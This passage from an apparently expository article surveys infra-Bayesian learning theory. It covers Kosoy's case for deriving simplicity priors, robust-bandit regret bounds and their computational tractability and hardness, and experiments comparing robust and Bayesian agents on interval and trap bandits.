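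Kosoy has proposed a further argument that would derive the prior instead of assuming it. It starts with an agent whose beliefs take a very general form that doesn't commit it to pessimism. Kosoy expects that something like the Hurwicz reduction would turn these beliefs into credal sets with maximin. Kosoy then requires the agent to be "opinionated", meaning that it has preferences about what happens in as many possible worlds as it can. An agent that gives a world zero weight doesn't care what its actions do there. Solomonoff's prior dominates every semicomputable measure, so it gives some weight to every world those measures describe. Kosoy suggests that a precise version of this requirement might single out an infra-Bayesian counterpart of Solomonoff's prior, or a different simplicity prior if a stricter condition replaces computability.

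Kosoy presents this as a possibility and has not proved either step. The second step faces a difficulty that also arises for ordinary priors. Kosoy calls Solomonoff's prior the unique semicomputable prior that dominates all the others, but it is unique only up to a constant factor, and weights that don't favour short descriptions can give a mixture that is just as universal. Agents with any of these priors, including the dogmatic one, care about the same worlds and are equally opinionated. To single out simplicity weights, the requirement would have to specify which worlds the agent should care about and how much it should care about each.

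## Guarantees and experiments for robust learners, 2024 to 2026

What an infra-Bayesian agent does when it has to act immediately depends on the starting weights of its hypotheses. Those weights should matter less if the agent faces the same kind of decision many times, because it can learn which hypothesis holds. Kosoy has proved how fast such an agent can learn, partly in work with Alexander Appel and Vinayak Pathak. Another group has built and tested a small infra-Bayesian agent.

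### The robust bandit game

A bandit problem is a repeated choice between options, called arms. In the standard stochastic version, each arm has a fixed but unknown distribution of rewards. Kosoy gave each arm a credal set instead and called the result an imprecise bandit, which later papers call a robust bandit. The game has four steps, and the last three repeat for T rounds.

1. The adversary picks a true hypothesis from a class that the learner knows. The hypothesis assigns a credal set to each arm.
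2. The learner picks an arm.
3. The adversary picks any distribution in that arm's credal set. Its choice can depend on everything that has happened so far.
4. Chance draws an outcome from this distribution. The learner sees the outcome and receives a reward, which a known formula calculates from the arm and the outcome.

An arm's guaranteed value is its lowest expected reward over the distributions in its credal set. If V is the highest guaranteed value of any arm under the true hypothesis, then

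regret = T · V − expected total reward

The comparator therefore knows the true hypothesis but not what the adversary will do within it.

Kosoy gives the example of a learner that sets a city's traffic lights each day. Residents drive to the beach or the cinema, and the expected total number of trips is fixed but unknown. How the trips divide between the two destinations depends on the weather, the films and the lights themselves, in ways nobody can model. The learner can discover the expected total, but it has to choose settings that work for any division. The adversary is a metaphor for the part of the traffic that is too hard to predict.

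### Why this comparator escapes the fair-coin result

Suppose each arm is a forecast of the next bit and the learner has log loss. If the opponent can pick any sequence of bits, the fair coin is the only minimax predictor, which rules out learning. The robust comparator changes this because it faces the same opponent as the learner.

| True hypothesis | Lowest loss the comparator can guarantee, per round | Regret of always forecasting 1/2, per round |
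|---|---|---|
| Any bit can come next | 1 bit | 0 |
| A one has a probability of at least 0.9 | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Every bit is a one | 0 | 1 bit |

If the next bit is unpredictable, the comparator loses a full bit too, so the learner has no regret. But if the true hypothesis rules anything out, a learner that always forecasts 1/2 accumulates regret every round. The learner therefore has to learn from the bits it sees to keep its regret low under all three hypotheses.

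This still depends on the hypothesis class. If the class contained a separate, exact hypothesis for every bit sequence, the comparator would again predict the whole sequence perfectly, and the fair coin would again be minimax.

Kosoy acknowledges that this notion of regret is weaker than the usual one for adversarial bandits, which compares the learner with the best single arm in hindsight. That comparison is not well defined here, because the adversary chooses an outcome only for the arm the learner played. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, add that when each round has several steps, regret relative to the best action in hindsight can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

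Under the weaker standard, a learner can still get more than worst-case rewards. Several hypotheses in the class can be true at once, such as "this arm's average reward is at least 0.5" and "this arm's average reward is at least 0.8". Appel and Kosoy point out that a learner with low regret on every hypothesis must get an average reward close to the highest that any true hypothesis guarantees. The learner can therefore take advantage of an environment that is better than the worst case, but only if its class includes a hypothesis that describes how the environment is better.

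### Regret of order √T

Kosoy's main theorem covers hypotheses that consist of linear equations for the expected outcome, such as the fixed total number of trips. It bounds the regret after T rounds by order √T, up to logarithmic factors. If the number of rounds grows from 10,000 to 1,000,000, the bound on total regret grows about tenfold, so the bound on average regret per round falls to about a tenth. The number of arms can be infinite and does not affect the bound.

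The proof uses an algorithm that keeps a set of hypotheses that are consistent with the data so far. It picks the one with the highest guaranteed value and plays that hypothesis's best arm until the data narrow the set substantially. The learner is optimistic about which hypothesis is true, but pessimistic about whatever that hypothesis leaves open. It either earns the high guaranteed value or soon sees outcomes that contradict the hypothesis.

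The bound also depends on the dimension of the hypothesis class and on two quantities that aren't needed in ordinary bandit theory. The first, which Kosoy calls the sine, measures how sharply the equations cut through the set of possible outcomes. Suppose the outcomes form a disc of radius 1 and a hypothesis fixes the expected height. At a height of 0.5, the horizontal position can be anything from −0.87 to 0.87, and an error of 0.01 in the height hardly changes this range. At a height of 0.99, the range is −0.14 to 0.14, and raising the height by 0.01 shrinks it to a single point. So near the edge of the disc, a tiny error in estimating the hypothesis can cause a large error in estimating the worst case. The second quantity is a kind of condition number. Kosoy's thesis proves that any bound of this type must depend on both.

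This learner has no prior. In the post *Linear infra-Bayesian bandits*, Kosoy avoids calling the result Bayesian, because the guarantee has to hold even for the hardest hypothesis. The same bound applies to every hypothesis in the class, whether its equations have short or long descriptions.

### A general theory and its equal weights

Appel and Kosoy ask which classes of hypotheses allow a learner's regret to grow no faster than T raised to some fixed power below 1. They answer this with the decision-estimation coefficient. Suppose the learner has an estimate of what each arm does. If a hypothesis that is hard to tell apart from this estimate using the arms the learner plays guarantees much more than the learner is earning, the learner may be missing out without noticing. The coefficient measures how large this loss can be if the learner chooses its arms well, and the parameter ε sets how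 closely a hypothesis must resemble the estimate to be considered.

If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and the learner can make good enough estimates, the learner can keep its regret below T raised to a fixed exponent less than one. No learner can do this if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε. The upper and lower bounds don't match. For example, when the coefficient shrinks like √ε, the best achievable regret could be anywhere between √T and T^(3/4), leaving aside the regret due to estimation.

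For the linear case, Appel and Kosoy reduce the dependence on the dimension of the class from quadratic to linear. They also improve an earlier bound from order T^(2/3) to order √T for tasks with several steps per round and a finite number of states.

The part of their method that makes the estimates does use weights over hypotheses. For a finite class of hypotheses, this part works like a betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor that starts with some of the money and bets against the market's predictions when they conflict with its hypothesis. The market sets its odds so that the total amount of money never changes. A bettor with a true hypothesis would profit reliably if the predictions stayed far from everything the hypothesis allows. But its winnings are limited by the total money in the market, so the predictions must become accurate.

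A market can be accurate in this sense and still overestimate rewards. If a true hypothesis is only that an arm's reward is at least 0.7, a market that keeps predicting 0.9 never conflicts with it, even if the reward is always 0.8. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, which profits when rewards are lower than the market predicts.

The pessimist starts with about half of the money, and the hypotheses share the rest equally. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total squared error relative to a true hypothesis is at most ln(2N/δ), where N is the number of hypotheses. If the shares are unequal, the same argument gives a bound of ln(1/(wδ)) for a true hypothesis with starting share w, which has the same form as the earlier bounds on log loss.

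Suppose there are 1,024 hypotheses and δ is 0.01. Equal shares give every hypothesis a bound of 12.2. A simplicity prior that gave the simplest hypothesis a share of 1/4 and the most complex a share of 2^(−20) would give them bounds of 6.0 and 18.5. Equal shares minimise the largest bound, just as equal weights were minimax for finitely many hypotheses that did not overlap.

The hypotheses in an infinite class can't have equal shares of the prior, so Appel and Kosoy choose finitely many hypotheses such that every other one is close to at least one of them, then widen the chosen credal sets to cover their neighbours. Closeness depends on the hypotheses' predictions, not their descriptions. The method gives no bound for an infinite class in which any two hypotheses make clearly different predictions for some arm. The class of all computable hypotheses is like this if there are infinitely many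 arms. So the theory does without simplicity weights partly because it doesn't cover the classes for which Solomonoff needed them.

### A learner that grows an ellipsoid

None of these bounds limits the learner's computing time. This is a serious gap, because Kosoy's reason for using incomplete hypotheses was that an agent has much less computing power than its world. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) closes the gap for one class of problems. In this class, the arms and the outcomes each form a ball, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that relate the arm to the expected outcome.

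The learner represents an arm x and an outcome y as a single vector, (1, x, y). The true equations confine the vectors of expected outcomes to a subspace, and the learner has to find enough of this subspace. It stores what it has found as an ellipsoid, which starts as a small ball. For example, if arms and outcomes are single numbers and the expected outcome is always half of x, the subspace is a plane, and the ellipsoid grows into a thin disc along it.

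A simple version of the learner repeats these steps:

1. For each arm, treat an expected outcome as possible if its vector lies inside the ellipsoid. If some arm has no possible outcome, choose that arm.
2. Otherwise, choose the arm with the highest worst-case reward over its possible outcomes.
3. Play the chosen arm for n rounds and average the outcomes. If the average lies outside the ellipsoid, stretch the ellipsoid to include it.

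The ellipsoid covers only the kinds of outcome that have already occurred. It leaves out bad outcomes that the adversary hasn't used yet, so the learner's estimate of what the best arm guarantees is either too high or only slightly too low. If the average outcome falls inside the ellipsoid, the learner earned at least its estimate, and its regret per round is at most about 1/√n. If the average falls outside, the learner may have done badly, but it stretches the ellipsoid. Each stretch increases the volume by a constant factor, so the learner can stretch it only about log n times. The learner may never identify the true hypothesis, but it doesn't need to know about outcomes that the adversary never uses.

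Ignoring constants and logarithms, the total regret over T rounds is at most n + T/√n. For a million rounds, the best n is 10,000, which makes both terms 10,000.

The improved version checks the average after every round and stops playing an arm as soon as the outcomes differ enough from earlier ones. It also replaces the ellipsoid's sharp boundary with a penalty that grows with distance. This reduces the regret to order √T, or about 1,000 on the same scale. GPT-6 Astra, an AI model from OpenAI, found this improvement from Kosoy and Pathak's accumulated notes. No learner can do better by more than logarithmic factors, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case and force regret of order √T.

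Like the earlier learners, this one has no simplicity weights. Its initial ball treats every direction alike.

### Small changes that make the problem hard

Kosoy and Pathak also prove that the problem becomes NP-hard if the outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball, if the arms form a polytope (a shape with flat faces and corners), or if the coefficients of the outcome in the equations depend on the arm. In each case, a polynomial-time learner with regret below T raised to a fixed power less than one would yield efficient, possibly randomised, algorithms for every problem in NP.

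The proof for polytopes uses the maximum cut problem, the problem of splitting the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. An arm assigns each point a number from −1 to 1, so the arms form a cube. The outcome has one coordinate for each link, plus a final coordinate that is the reward. The hypothesis sets each link's coordinate to a small multiple of the difference between the numbers at its two ends. Since the outcome must stay inside a ball, larger differences limit how negative the reward can be. The best arm therefore makes the differences across links as large as possible. Some corner of the cube, where every number is −1 or 1, always achieves this, and grouping the points by their numbers at such a corner gives a maximum cut.

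Knowing the true hypothesis doesn't help here, because finding its best arm is already hard. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case where the best arm is easy to find once the hypothesis is known, but learning is still hard.

These results matter for simplicity priors because a hypothesis with a short description can still be too hard for an agent with limited computing power to use. In the cube example, a list of the network's links is enough to specify a hypothesis. But the number of corners doubles with each extra point, and no known algorithm finds the best corner efficiently. A prior that counts only description length doesn't account for this difficulty.

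### Experiments with intervals and traps

Aryal and colleagues built a small infra-Bayesian agent and compared it with Bayesian ones. In one experiment, an unknown process chooses new reward probabilities for two arms at each step. Arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4.

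Aryal and colleagues compared an agent that uses the worst-case rule with Bayesian agents that were certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, and some of those Bayesian agents chose arm 1. But they acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed values would also choose arm 2, because its average would be 0.6 and arm 1's would be 0.5. The experiment shows that some priors lead to a worse guarantee, but it doesn't show that an agent needs the worst-case rule to avoid this.

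The robust agent doesn't learn in this experiment, even if arm 1 keeps giving more reward. If arm 1 gives a reward with probability 0.7 and arm 2 with probability 0.4, the agent gets an average of 0.3 less per step than an agent given these probabilities. Its robust bandit regret is still zero, because the comparator is given only the intervals and would also play arm 2. An agent that minimised worst-case regret relative to one given the true probabilities would play arm 2 only five-eighths of the time, which would limit its expected regret to about 0.19 per step.

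In another experiment, one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. These are the only payoffs in a safe world, but in a risky world the agent also sometimes loses 1,000 when it pulls the 0.7 arm. The robust agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm is better rewarded, but assumes the worst about whether the world is risky. Regret is measured against an agent that knows the world it is in.

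| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Robust | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, gives risk 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, gives risk 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | Robust | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, gives risk 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

The Bayesian agents in the table are greedy, meaning they always play the arm with the highest expected reward. Thompson sampling instead picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and plays that hypothesis's best arm. This barely helps the Bayesian that underestimates the risk, whose median regret is still 595.2.

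The robust agent and the well-informed Bayesian have identical results because they follow nearly the same rule. A risky world is never better than a safe one, so the robust agent's worst case is always the risky world, and it acts like a Bayesian that is certain the world is risky. In mostly safe worlds, the robust agent does poorly because it plays the worse arm almost every time, while the Bayesian quickly finds the better one.

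The results also depend on the two priors in the comparison. The reported regrets are consistent with runs of 100 rounds and a 1% chance of catastrophe each time the agent plays the trap. Once an agent knows which arm has the higher reward, playing that arm gains 0.4 per round in a safe world and loses 9.6 in a risky one. A Bayesian agent therefore avoids the arm if it thinks the probability of a risky world is above 4%. An agent that gave safe and risky worlds equal weight would be about as cautious as the robust agent.

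Aryal and colleagues did not test a simplicity prior, but the same calculation suggests how an agent using one would behave. A risky world needs a longer description than a safe one because the description has to include the trap. If the trap adds four bits, the prior gives the risky world a probability of about 6%, and the agent avoids the higher-reward arm. If it adds five bits, the probability falls to about 3%, and the agent plays that arm until a catastrophe raises its estimate of the risk.
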